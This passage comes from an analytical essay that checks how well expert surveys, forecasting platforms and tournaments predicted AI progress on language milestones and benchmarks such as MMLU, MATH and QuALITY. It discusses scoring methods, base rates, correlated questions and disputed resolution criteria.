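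| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Interpolation | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Levermore acknowledges that rounding down makes the experts look more conservative than they were, and thinks it penalises them unfairly. It makes their scores worse than they should be on tasks that became feasible, but better than they should be on tasks that didn't. It also makes the forecast for the essay jump from 10% to 50% at the end of the seventh year, although the experts' views didn't change then. For tasks whose 10% date was still in the future, Levermore rounded up to 10%, which makes the experts look less conservative than they were.

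A straight line is only a guess about what the surveyed researchers would have said. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who ran the survey, instead fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For the median essay answers, such a curve gives about 39% at 5.5 years, nearly the same as the straight line.

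A gamma curve doesn't always fit a respondent's answers well, because it has only two adjustable numbers and can't pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent to the 2023 edition who gave a 90% chance by 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. The fit matters when scoring one person, but much less when scoring the average of a large group.

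The wording of the question matters more than the curve. Half of the researchers were given years and asked for probabilities. The median probability they gave for the essay being feasible within ten years was 25%, whereas the other half's dates imply about 65%. Grace and colleagues average the two framings, which helps explain why their estimate for the essay is 2026, while the median answer to the date question corresponds to 2023.

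### Questions that haven't resolved

Questions that ask when something will happen have a built-in bias, because the events that come early resolve first. Dillon's study included 41 such questions, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than the crowd's median date, and five of those six resolved before the date by which the crowd had given the event only a 25% chance of happening.

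Those seven are weak evidence that AI progressed faster than forecast, because they include only resolved questions. If a crowd expects an event around 2035, the question can resolve by 2021 only if the crowd's date was much too late. Questions on which the crowd expected progress too soon remain unresolved, so an average over resolved questions leaves them out.

Dillon therefore looked up the chance the crowd had given each of the 41 questions of resolving by the time of the study. The last column below gives the number of questions in each band multiplied by the band's limits.

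| Crowd's chance of resolution by then | Questions | Resolved | Resolutions to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 | 0 to 7.5 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 | 3.75 to 5 |

For the eleven questions in the lower three rows, the crowd's probabilities implied that between 5.75 and 8.5 of the events would happen, and four did. The top row provides little evidence, since a question in it could have had a 1% chance or a 24% chance. Across all 41 questions, the total of seven is within the range that the forecasts allowed. The results are therefore no longer evidence that the crowd expected too little progress, and if anything they weakly suggest that it expected too much.

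Even this correction assumes that the event in an unresolved question hasn't happened. Commenters argued that one of the questions in the bottom row should already have resolved, which would make the count three out of five. The person who wrote many other unresolved questions told Dillon they planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later that still hadn't happened. SuperGLUE's few-shot question has the same problem, since a model has very likely met its terms without anyone submitting the score. Before counting a question as "not yet", the checker has to find out whether the event didn't happen or nobody recorded it.

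### Eleven events instead of seventeen

Questions with a fixed deadline largely avoid this bias, because they resolve "no" if the deadline passes without the event. Dillon found 41 such questions about whether an AI development would occur by a given date, most of them within a few months. Adding up a crowd's probabilities gives the number of events it expects. The median forecasts added up to about 17.5 events, and 11 occurred.

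If the questions were independent and the crowd's probabilities were right, 11 or fewer events would occur only about 2.5% of the time. This looks like good evidence that the crowd expected too much, but it depends heavily on which forecasts represent the crowd. When Dillon used the 25th percentile of the forecasts on each question instead of the median, the expected total was 13.65 and the probability of 11 or fewer rose to 25%.

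The outcomes are also probably not independent. A new training method can make several developments happen together, and a chip shortage can delay them all. Dillon notes that bitcoin mining drove up chip prices and threw one result far off the forecast. When outcomes move together, totals far from the average become more common because many questions miss in the same direction at once.

By a rough calculation, the total would typically vary by about 2.9 events around 17.5 if the questions were independent. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.05, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, it would typically vary by about 5 events. The chance of 11 or fewer would then be about 12%, which few people would call surprising. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so the 2.5% is best taken as a lower limit.

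Some of the forecast events also failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with the pace of research. In some cases nobody seemed to have tried to improve on a record. In another, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required its makers to submit it to a journal, and they didn't. These forecasts failed as worded, and the crowd can fairly lose points for overlooking such obstacles, but the failures are weak evidence that the crowd overestimated the technology.

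### Telling skill from luck

It takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better than another. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster, who always states the true chance, with one who is always 10 percentage points off. If the true chances are all 50%, the perfect forecaster scores 0.25 and the other averages 0.26. Luck moves the weaker forecaster's score by about 0.1 on a single question, ten times the gap between the two, and moves their average by about 0.1/√*N* over *N* questions. After 100 questions, the effect of luck is as large as the gap, and the weaker forecaster still has the better score about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, this falls to about 2%.

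In practice, a checker compares two imperfect forecasters. MacKay calculates that if their probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average scores over 100 questions have to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. MacKay won the first York contest by 0.002 and concludes that the winner "had probably got lucky".

In a simulation, Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* found that a forecaster who was 6.5 points off on average would beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test would detect the difference less than half the time.

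Large contests make this worse. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. The best all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants made errors that happened to lean towards what occurred. Aldous admits that it is unrealistic to treat people's errors as unrelated, since contestants who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. The very best did win more often when Aldous made everyone less accurate. Still, a contest winner's methods deserve less attention than they usually get until the winner has done well again on new questions.

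All of these numbers assume unrelated questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, made variety a goal for their own 1,499 questions because correlated ones carry less statistical power. If every pair of outcomes among *n* questions has correlation *r*, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, 40 questions are worth 4.5. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

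Results on language benchmarks are likely to be correlated in this way. RoBERTa and its successors raised the records on GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd schemas within months of one another, so a single judgment about the effect of larger models and more training data could have made a forecaster right or wrong about all three. The four SuperGLUE questions on Metaculus are even more closely related, since they concern one benchmark and DeBERTa largely determined the answers to two of them. They are much weaker evidence of the crowd's general ability than four questions on unrelated subjects would be.

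### Comparing a forecast with a simple rival

A Brier score of 0.2 may be excellent on hard questions and embarrassing on easy ones. To allow for difficulty, a checker can calculate a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a simple rival on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ rival's score).

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only equals the rival, and negative for one who does worse. Against a rival who says 50%, the failed SuperGLUE forecast has a skill score of 1 − 0.7225 ÷ 0.25 = −1.89.

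In its own analysis of AI questions, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 for the crowd on 64 yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On 88 questions about numbers and dates, the crowd's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The skill scores are 0.17 and 0.44. Metaculus concludes that its forecasters did better on the second kind of question. That comparison is unreliable because an even spread is easy to beat when the question writer has allowed a very wide range. MacKay goes further and argues that scores from different sets of events can't be compared fairly.

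A tougher baseline is the base rate, the share of similar events that usually happen. Weather forecasters routinely use this baseline. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), for example, measures skill against *p*(1 − *p*), the score from always stating the long-run frequency *p*.

The crowd in Dillon's study had a Brier score of 0.203, and how good that is depends on the baseline. Its skill is 0.19 relative to always forecasting 50%. But only 11 of the 41 developments happened, and always forecasting 27% would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd. Nobody knew the 27% in advance, so a fairer baseline could be the usual share of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that resolve "yes", which Bosse and colleagues put at about 30%. Always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.197, also slightly better than the crowd.

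The difference between 0.197 and 0.203 is too small to show that the rival was really better. But on these 41 questions, the crowd's judgement about each development gave it no visible advantage over someone who knew only that most such questions resolve "no".

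## Expert surveys and milestones described in words

Questions on forecasting sites usually name a benchmark or a contest. Surveys of AI researchers more often ask when AI will reach milestones, which are capabilities described in words. A milestone such as "write a good school essay" is closer to what most people mean by understanding language than a SuperGLUE score is, but somebody has to judge whether a machine has reached it, and careful judges disagree.

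### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The survey had 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling book, and each respondent saw only a random few. Respondents were asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would.

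Half of the respondents estimated the dates by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half estimated the probability of reaching it within ten years and within two longer periods.

Seven of the milestones test language fairly directly. Three are about answering questions: factual ones ("How many species of lizard can be found in Great Britain?"), open-ended ones (why the lights dim when the microwave goes on) and ones with no agreed answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor. For the first two, the machine has to find the answers on the internet and beat an expert who also has internet access. The other four are:

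- translating about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most kinds of text and most popular languages
- handling telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more than they do
- writing a high-school history essay that earns high marks and passes plagiarism detectors
- transcribing speech in various accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical person

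The table compares the survey's medians with two sets of verdicts from 2023, one by Levermore and one by the writer Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Milestone | Median, date question | Median, both questions combined | Levermore, February 2023 | Alexander, mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | Met | Met in 2022 |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | Not met | Not met |
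| Translation | 2023 | 2024 | Not met | Not met |
| School essay | 2023 | 2026 | Not met | Met in 2023 |
| Transcription | 2026 | 2024 | Met | Met in 2022 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2026 | Met | Met in 2022 |
| Questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2026 | Met | Met in 2022 |

None of these medians is precise. Between 31 and 47 people gave estimates for each of the seven milestones, and only about half of them answered the date question, so each date in the second column is based on roughly 15 to 25 answers.

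### Ten milestones met, about nine expected

Levermore scored all 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. A lab might take a year to carry out a task that had just become feasible, so the scoring covered what the experts had expected within five and a half years of the survey. It used only the date question, because the earliest year in the probability question was still three years away.

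Levermore counted ten milestones as met, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 to allow for doubtful cases. The experts had expected about nine, a figure Levermore estimated by eye and that interpolation puts at 9.2. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore calculated that they would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times closer. Both scores are worse, so the experts showed no obvious lean towards optimism or pessimism.

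Levermore's rounding of each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90% hardly affects the total, since interpolating the probabilities gives 0.22 instead of 0.21. The comparison with the alternatives is less secure. Applying the rounding rule to Levermore's own table reproduces the 0.21 but gives only about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, so the experts still do better, but by a smaller margin than Levermore reported.

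A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it sounds. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215, although nobody knew that share in 2016.

To test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore also shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the originals. But this was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. The experts did know something about the order, but less than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 suggests.

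### Two errors that cancelled out

Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, looked at which milestones the experts had got wrong and found that progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming. Levermore had noticed the same pattern.

Interpolated from their date answers, the experts' expected number of language milestones feasible in time was about 2.2 of seven, while Levermore counted four. Adding two related milestones, writing simple Python code and explaining a program's moves in a game, raises the expected number only to 2.6 and the count to six. The experts also expected 2.4 of four other tasks to be feasible, but none had been achieved. These tasks were beating people at StarCraft, at Angry Birds and at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry.

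The total of ten against nine was close because the experts' errors on different kinds of task went in opposite directions and offset each other. On the seven language milestones alone, their Brier score was about 0.39, clearly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Seven related milestones are too few to prove much, but the 0.39 is more relevant than the total to whether experts in the 2016 survey foresaw progress in language.

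### The disputed verdicts

The judges agreed on most of the seven language milestones, and where they disagreed the evidence was thin.

For the essay milestone, Levermore looked for a high-scoring school essay written entirely by ChatGPT and didn't find one. A teacher gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Levermore later judged an essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot good enough, but too late for the February cut-off. Alexander counted the milestone as met in 2023. Cotra agreed, adding that GPT-4 also did pretty well in college classes.

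For translation, Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. The other evidence was that the newspaper Le Monde had journalists edit the machine-assisted translations for its English edition. Both points are weak, because the friends were judging their own work and a national newspaper needs much better English than an untrained bilingual person can be expected to produce. One commenter on the scoring said AI usually translated between English and Italian better than they did but handled idioms poorly.

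Levermore counted the transcription milestone as met because it requires only the accuracy of a typical person, and OpenAI had said that its speech model, Whisper, approached human accuracy in English when compared with professional transcribers. But the milestone also requires transcribing speech in a noisy room with a variety of accents, and a reader who tried Whisper on such a recording thought a typical person would have done better.

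Even the same judge could score a milestone differently at different times. In a comment on Levermore's scoring, Alexander planned to count translation as met, after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and transcription as not met. The table Alexander eventually published lists translation as not met and transcription as met.

These choices matter more than the arithmetic. The rounding rule put all three milestones at 10%, so changing any one verdict moves the overall Brier score by 0.8 ÷ 32 = 0.025. If transcription doesn't count, the experts' score improves to 0.19. If transcription, translation and the essay all count, it worsens to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. Counting more of these milestones as met worsens the experts' score because they had thought each was unlikely by then.

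### Feasible but not done

The experts forecast what a lab could do, but Levermore checked what labs had publicly done. Labs leave many feasible things undone or do them in private, so a count of public achievements underestimates what was feasible, as Levermore acknowledged.

The clearest case is Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The experts gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players within six years. It hadn't by 2023, but Levermore thought this was mainly because no leading lab had seriously tried. Levermore guessed there was a 40% to 50% chance that a year's effort by the top labs would have achieved two of four neglected game and robotics tasks.

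The essay milestone raises the same problem, although in this case a lab was working on the capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after the cut-off. Levermore agreed that GPT-4's abilities seemed fully developed by February, but still required public evidence. Under the survey's definition, writing the essay was very probably feasible by February.

This bias improves the experts' score when an uncounted achievement is one they thought unlikely, and worsens it when they thought the achievement likely. Most of the language milestones had a low rounded probability, so the undercount improves the experts' score on them.

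A survey can avoid the difficulty by asking about something that can be checked. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when milestones would be achieved and made public. Forecasters then have to predict what labs will want to do as well as what they can do, but checking the forecasts later takes far less guesswork. The researchers changed so many other questions that much of their data can't be compared directly with the 2016 answers, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

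### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions, and 738 researchers took part. Their responses predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November.

Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 answers "mind-boggling" but judged the new answers exceptionally poor. Nine milestones were met earlier than the median respondent expected, and none were met on time or late. For eight of the nine, respondents had put the chance of such an early date below 10%.

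Some of the nine milestones had already happened. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the 2022 respondents didn't expect AI to play well enough to win that tournament until 2027. They expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in 2025, though Alexander dates that milestone to 2021.

One defence is that these were trick questions. People don't expect to be asked when something will happen if it already has, so respondents may have assumed that the milestones were harder than they were. Alexander responds with five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed, three of which involved answering questions. The median respondent expected factual questions to take four and a half years, open-ended questions five, and questions with no agreed answer ten. Because "feasible" means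 achievable within a year, the correct answer for all three was zero.

The judges who dated these milestones for Alexander may have been lenient. ChatGPT couldn't search the web at launch, and two of the milestones require finding the answers on the internet. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts also argued that language models shouldn't count as meeting the Python milestone, since they had trained on code that already contained the answer. A stricter judge might move some dates by a year or so, but the 2022 respondents' forecasts would still be several years too late for most of the question-answering tasks.

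Alexander suspects that a similar group did so much worse six years later because respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. The median wait for factual questions was five years in 2016 and four and a half in 2022. For questions with no agreed answer, it was ten years both times. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years, halfway between no change, which would mean respondents had kept the same dates, and six years, which would mean they had kept the same waits.

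The 2016 experts may have done well partly because guesses of five to ten years happened to match what came next. This fits the data, but so does the simpler explanation that most of these researchers worked on other things and hadn't followed language models closely. Either way, the 2022 results are a good reason to trust the 2016 ones less. If the experts had a reliable method in 2016, it should have worked better in 2022, when the answer was only months away.

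### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round from October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents (15% of those contacted) from six publication venues and around 250 estimates for each milestone.

Expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated milestones and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average wait shortened by about two years. Among people who answered the date question, the wait shortened for all seven language milestones. It fell by about 1.2 years for the essay and telephone banking, and by five years for questions with no agreed answer. Only three of these seven changes (transcription and the two harder kinds of question) were clearly larger than chance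 would produce.

The surveyed researchers responded only modestly to ChatGPT. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. A year after ChatGPT came out, researchers expected 15 of the 18 tasks to arrive later than respondents had expected in 2016.

The third round again included every 2016 task, whether or not anyone thought it had been achieved, and the fitted curves can't assign any probability to dates before the survey. Even if every respondent had known that a milestone was already met, the published median would have been a date shortly after October 2023. A survey could easily fix this by adding an "already feasible" option. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the third round as the most recent large survey of experts.

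### Asking for a year or for a probability

A person who thinks a milestone has an even chance of arriving within ten years should answer "ten years" to the date question and "50%" to the probability question. The two halves of the survey sample, each asked one of these questions, often gave inconsistent answers. In 2016, the median date for an even chance of a top-forty song was ten years away, but people asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%. For sorting images into unfamiliar categories, one half put the even chance around 2020 and the other put it at 2026.

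The effect is just as large for human-level AI. In 2023, people who answered the date question put an even chance of it 17 years away, while those who answered the probability question put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues say that the probability question has produced systematically later forecasts in all three surveys. Levermore is less sure that this holds for individual tasks. In a sample of ten tasks from 2016, the probability question produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

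The surveys don't establish which question gives more accurate answers. The essay-writing milestone offers a small test, since the ten years have passed and AI has met it. The 65% implied by the date question earns a better Brier score (0.12) than the 25% from the probability question (0.56). One milestone can't settle which question is better, but the difference is large enough that anyone checking a quoted forecast has to say which half of the sample it came from.

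Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes forecasts even more than the choice of question does. In every round, forecasts for when machines will outperform people at all tasks and at all occupations have differed by more than sixty years, though the two seem to describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Full automation may seem harder in the occupations question because respondents have just thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs. Also, only the tasks question asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

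### The language milestones in late 2026

The ten-year median forecasts from 2016 reached their target date in mid-2026, so the seven language milestones can be graded again. The probabilities below come from the date question.

| Milestone | Chance of being feasible by mid-2026 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 90% | Met |
| Telephone banking | 90% | Very probably feasible |
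| Translation | 65% | Very probably met |
| School essay | 65% | Met |
| Open-ended questions | 50% | Met |
| Questions with no agreed answer | 50% | Met |
| Transcription | 50% | Met |

Five of these are fairly easy to judge. Models can search the web, which removes the main objection to the question-answering milestones, and few people would now deny that AI can write a good school essay. Whisper came close to the speech recognition milestone, and the technology has had four more years to improve since then.

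It is harder to say when the translation milestone was met than whether it was met. The standard is the performance of an untrained bilingual person, and models were near it in 2023, when the judges still decided they had not met it. The milestone covers most popular languages and most kinds of text, so a model could meet the standard between English and Italian years before it did so for the rest. The median forecast of 2023 was probably a little early, and the combined median of 2024 may well have been right.

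Telephone banking is the least certain milestone. The system must handle unusual requests by voice and annoy customers no more than people do, and only a bank's own comparison could show that directly. But the survey asked what a leading lab could build within a year, and by that standard such a system is very likely feasible now.

If all seven language milestones count as met, the experts' Brier score is 0.15, much better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every milestone a 50% chance. They were still somewhat too cautious, since they expected only 4.6 milestones to be met. If telephone banking doesn't count, the score rises to 0.26 and the advantage disappears, because they had given it a 90% chance. If translation doesn't count either, the score is 0.30.

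The improvement from 0.39 at five and a half years shows how much the result can depend on when the forecasts are checked. After ten years, the experts were mostly right that these tasks would become feasible, but they were much worse at predicting the order. They expected machines to handle telephone banking four years before they could handle open-ended questions or transcribe noisy speech, yet telephone banking is the only one of the seven tasks that a reasonable judge might still not count as feasible.

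## Forecasting tournaments, crowd forecasts and trend lines

Forecasting contests ask participants for probabilities and reward accuracy, whereas survey respondents face no penalty for naming a careless date. Since 2021, several contests have included questions about how well AI would score on a given benchmark by a given date. Two of those benchmarks test language: MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages.

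### Two tests that were hard in 2022

MMLU's questions are multiple choice, and many come from practice papers for real exams. Ajeya Cotra notes that most models did little better than guessing when MMLU came out in September 2020. Its designers wanted a harder test because models were beating people on existing language benchmarks despite understanding language much less well. Since MMLU also tests knowledge, a forecast about it is only partly a forecast about language understanding.

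*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing reading. Freelancers read a whole story or article, which takes about 25 minutes on average, and wrote ten questions about it. Other people then tried each question with only 45 seconds to look at the text. A question counted as hard if at most two of them got it right and readers with unlimited time still agreed on the answer. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard. One asks what worries a character called Dr. Lessing about his book. Searching the story for a keyword won't find the answer, which is that having to back up his claims might make him less objective.

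People answered 93.5% of the test questions correctly, and 89.1% of the hard ones. The best model the team trained scored 55.4% and 46.1%. But a model given only the questions and options scored 43.3% overall. About 60% of the best model's lead over guessing could therefore be achieved without the passage, the same weakness researchers had found in MNLI. This shortcut can't account for the scores above 80% that models reached by 2023.

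### The forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The benchmarks were MMLU, MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), a test of recognising images altered to fool a model, and a test of classifying videos.

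| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |

The forecasters expected MMLU to rise by 13 points, and it rose by more than 23. Their probability distributions were also too narrow, so the result fell in the far tail of their combined forecast. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video, but somewhat slower on the altered images.

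Hypermind's interface may have been part of the problem, because it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit was why the MMLU result fell outside Lifland's own 90% range. A wider spread would have made the miss less severe, but it wouldn't have moved the middle of the forecast from 57% to 67%.

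The miss on MATH was much larger, but it depended more on luck, because forecasting a benchmark record partly means forecasting when results will be published. Cotra points out that the paper reporting 50% appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, and that the best published score until then was about 7%. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

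Machine learning researchers probably wouldn't have done better than the forecasters. When the contest began, Steinhardt thought the forecasts for MATH implied surprisingly fast progress, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. Hardly any machine learning researchers had registered forecasts, so the evidence for what they expected is mostly anecdotal.

### The 2023 round

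After this result, Steinhardt decided to make forecasts too, and in July 2022 registered a set for 30 June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives the forecasts and the reasons for them, and says that they came from a one-hour exercise with Steinhardt's research group.

The record on MMLU that day was 86.4%, which GPT-4 had reached in March with five solved examples in its prompt. This was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so the forecast was a little too low, but the result was not surprising. The result on MATH was 69.6%, at Steinhardt's 41st percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day in July were similar but slightly higher.

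Hypermind's forecasters missed the MMLU result again. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%, which was more than the crowd expected after another year of work. Hypermind did better on MATH, where the result fell within its forecast range.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the AI experts in a large 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and Hypermind last. This ranking is useful but weak, because it covers only two questions and Steinhardt was ranking himself among the contestants. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus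 expected in August 2023. Their places in the ranking therefore depend on Metaculus having been right.

One person who entered both Hypermind's contest and the tournament skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. Anyone with the same knowledge who did forecast would have made the crowd look better at forecasting than it was.

Final crowd medians need even more caution. Metaculus put all of its MMLU dates into one question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). On the part that resolved at 86.4, the last median was 86.6, but 86.4 is GPT-4's score, which had been public for more than three months by the end of June 2023. The lower quartile was 85.6, so the crowd still gave at least a 25% chance to results below a score that OpenAI had already announced. Some forecasters may have doubted that GPT-4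 was eligible, and others had probably stopped updating.

### What counted as a score on MATH

Disputes about MATH show how much it can matter which scores are eligible. In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run programs, nearly 15 points above the June record. The paper came too late to change the June result, but readers argued about whether scores obtained with programs should count towards later results.

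One reader saw nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled out calculators. One of MATH's creators replied that they had excluded them in early 2022, in a comment under a different Metaculus question. They also gave good reasons for doing so. The competitions ban calculators, the people tested for the human scores worked without them, and a program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The creator thought calculators were fine for MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

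The first reader was right about the wording, because a comment under another question isn't part of a resolution criterion, but the creator was right about the purpose of the test. A forecast of 80% on MATH could therefore come true as worded without meeting the question's intent. One more sentence in the question would have prevented this mismatch.

A similar rule determined whether the Metaculus crowd's forecast was too high or too low in June 2023. The crowd's final median in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3, about seven points above the official 69.6. The paper that supplied the official figure also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data the rules didn't allow. If that method had counted, the crowd's median would have been slightly too low.

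### The persuasion tournament

The largest of these contests was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the tournament rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

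By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI results.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
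| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, each of these percentages most naturally means the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. The threshold is the result itself and was not chosen in advance, so it would be a mistake to compute a Brier score as if these were ordinary yes-or-no forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give such thresholds a 50% chance on average, and 7% or less about one time in fourteen. On this reading, the MMLU result fell at about the 93rd percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 75th percentile of the experts'.

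The two language results alone are modest evidence against the superforecasters. If MMLU and QuALITY were unrelated, a calibrated group would have about an 8% chance of seeing a pair of results as far above its expectations as theirs were. For the experts, the chance is 35%, so their results are unsurprising. But the two tests are closely related, since one strong model can raise both scores, so the 8% figure makes the superforecasters look worse than they should. The stronger evidence against them is that all four AI results went in the same direction, along with Hypermind's earlier misses.

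The 2024 MMLU score was also slightly closer to the superforecasters' predictions than Metaculus had expected. In August 2023, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and the actual score was just below it.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI may depend on very few people. According to Hadshar, only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI, and nine answered another. Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount. So the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress wasn't part of a general tendency to underestimate technology.

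### Two verdicts on QuALITY

The Forecasting Research Institute lists QuALITY among the tests on which models did significantly better than forecasters had anticipated, but models did worse on it than Metaculus forecasters had anticipated. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) resolved at 69.7, while the median of its 36 forecasters was 80.6. The result was also below the middle half of their forecast, which ran from 71.4 to 89.3.

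The Metaculus figure is easy to trace to the QuALITY leaderboard, which Pang and colleagues maintain. The best system on it at the deadline of 1 January 2025 was an entry from September 2024 built on GPT-4o. The leaderboard lists four numbers for each system.

| Measure | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 83.1 | 93.5 |
| Accuracy, hard questions | 77.3 | 89.1 |
| SAT-style score, all questions | 77.5 | 91.4 |
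| SAT-style score, hard questions | 69.7 | 85.4 |

The SAT-style score, named after the American college entrance exam, subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. If a system answers everything and its accuracy is *a*, its score is

*a* − (1 − *a*)/3 = (4*a* − 1)/3.

A guesser with 25% accuracy gets an adjusted score of 0. The best system's 77.3% accuracy on the hard questions becomes (4 × 0.773 − 1)/3 = 69.7%, the figure Metaculus used. The crowd's median forecast of 80.6 corresponds to an unadjusted accuracy of about 85.5%, so the best system fell about eight points short in unadjusted accuracy.

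The institute's summary gives the probabilities but not the score or the measure behind them, so more than one explanation is possible. If the tournament used accuracy on all questions, its result for the same system would be 83.1, or 13.4 points above Metaculus's. A forecast of "75 on QuALITY" would have been too low by that measure and too high by the one Metaculus used.

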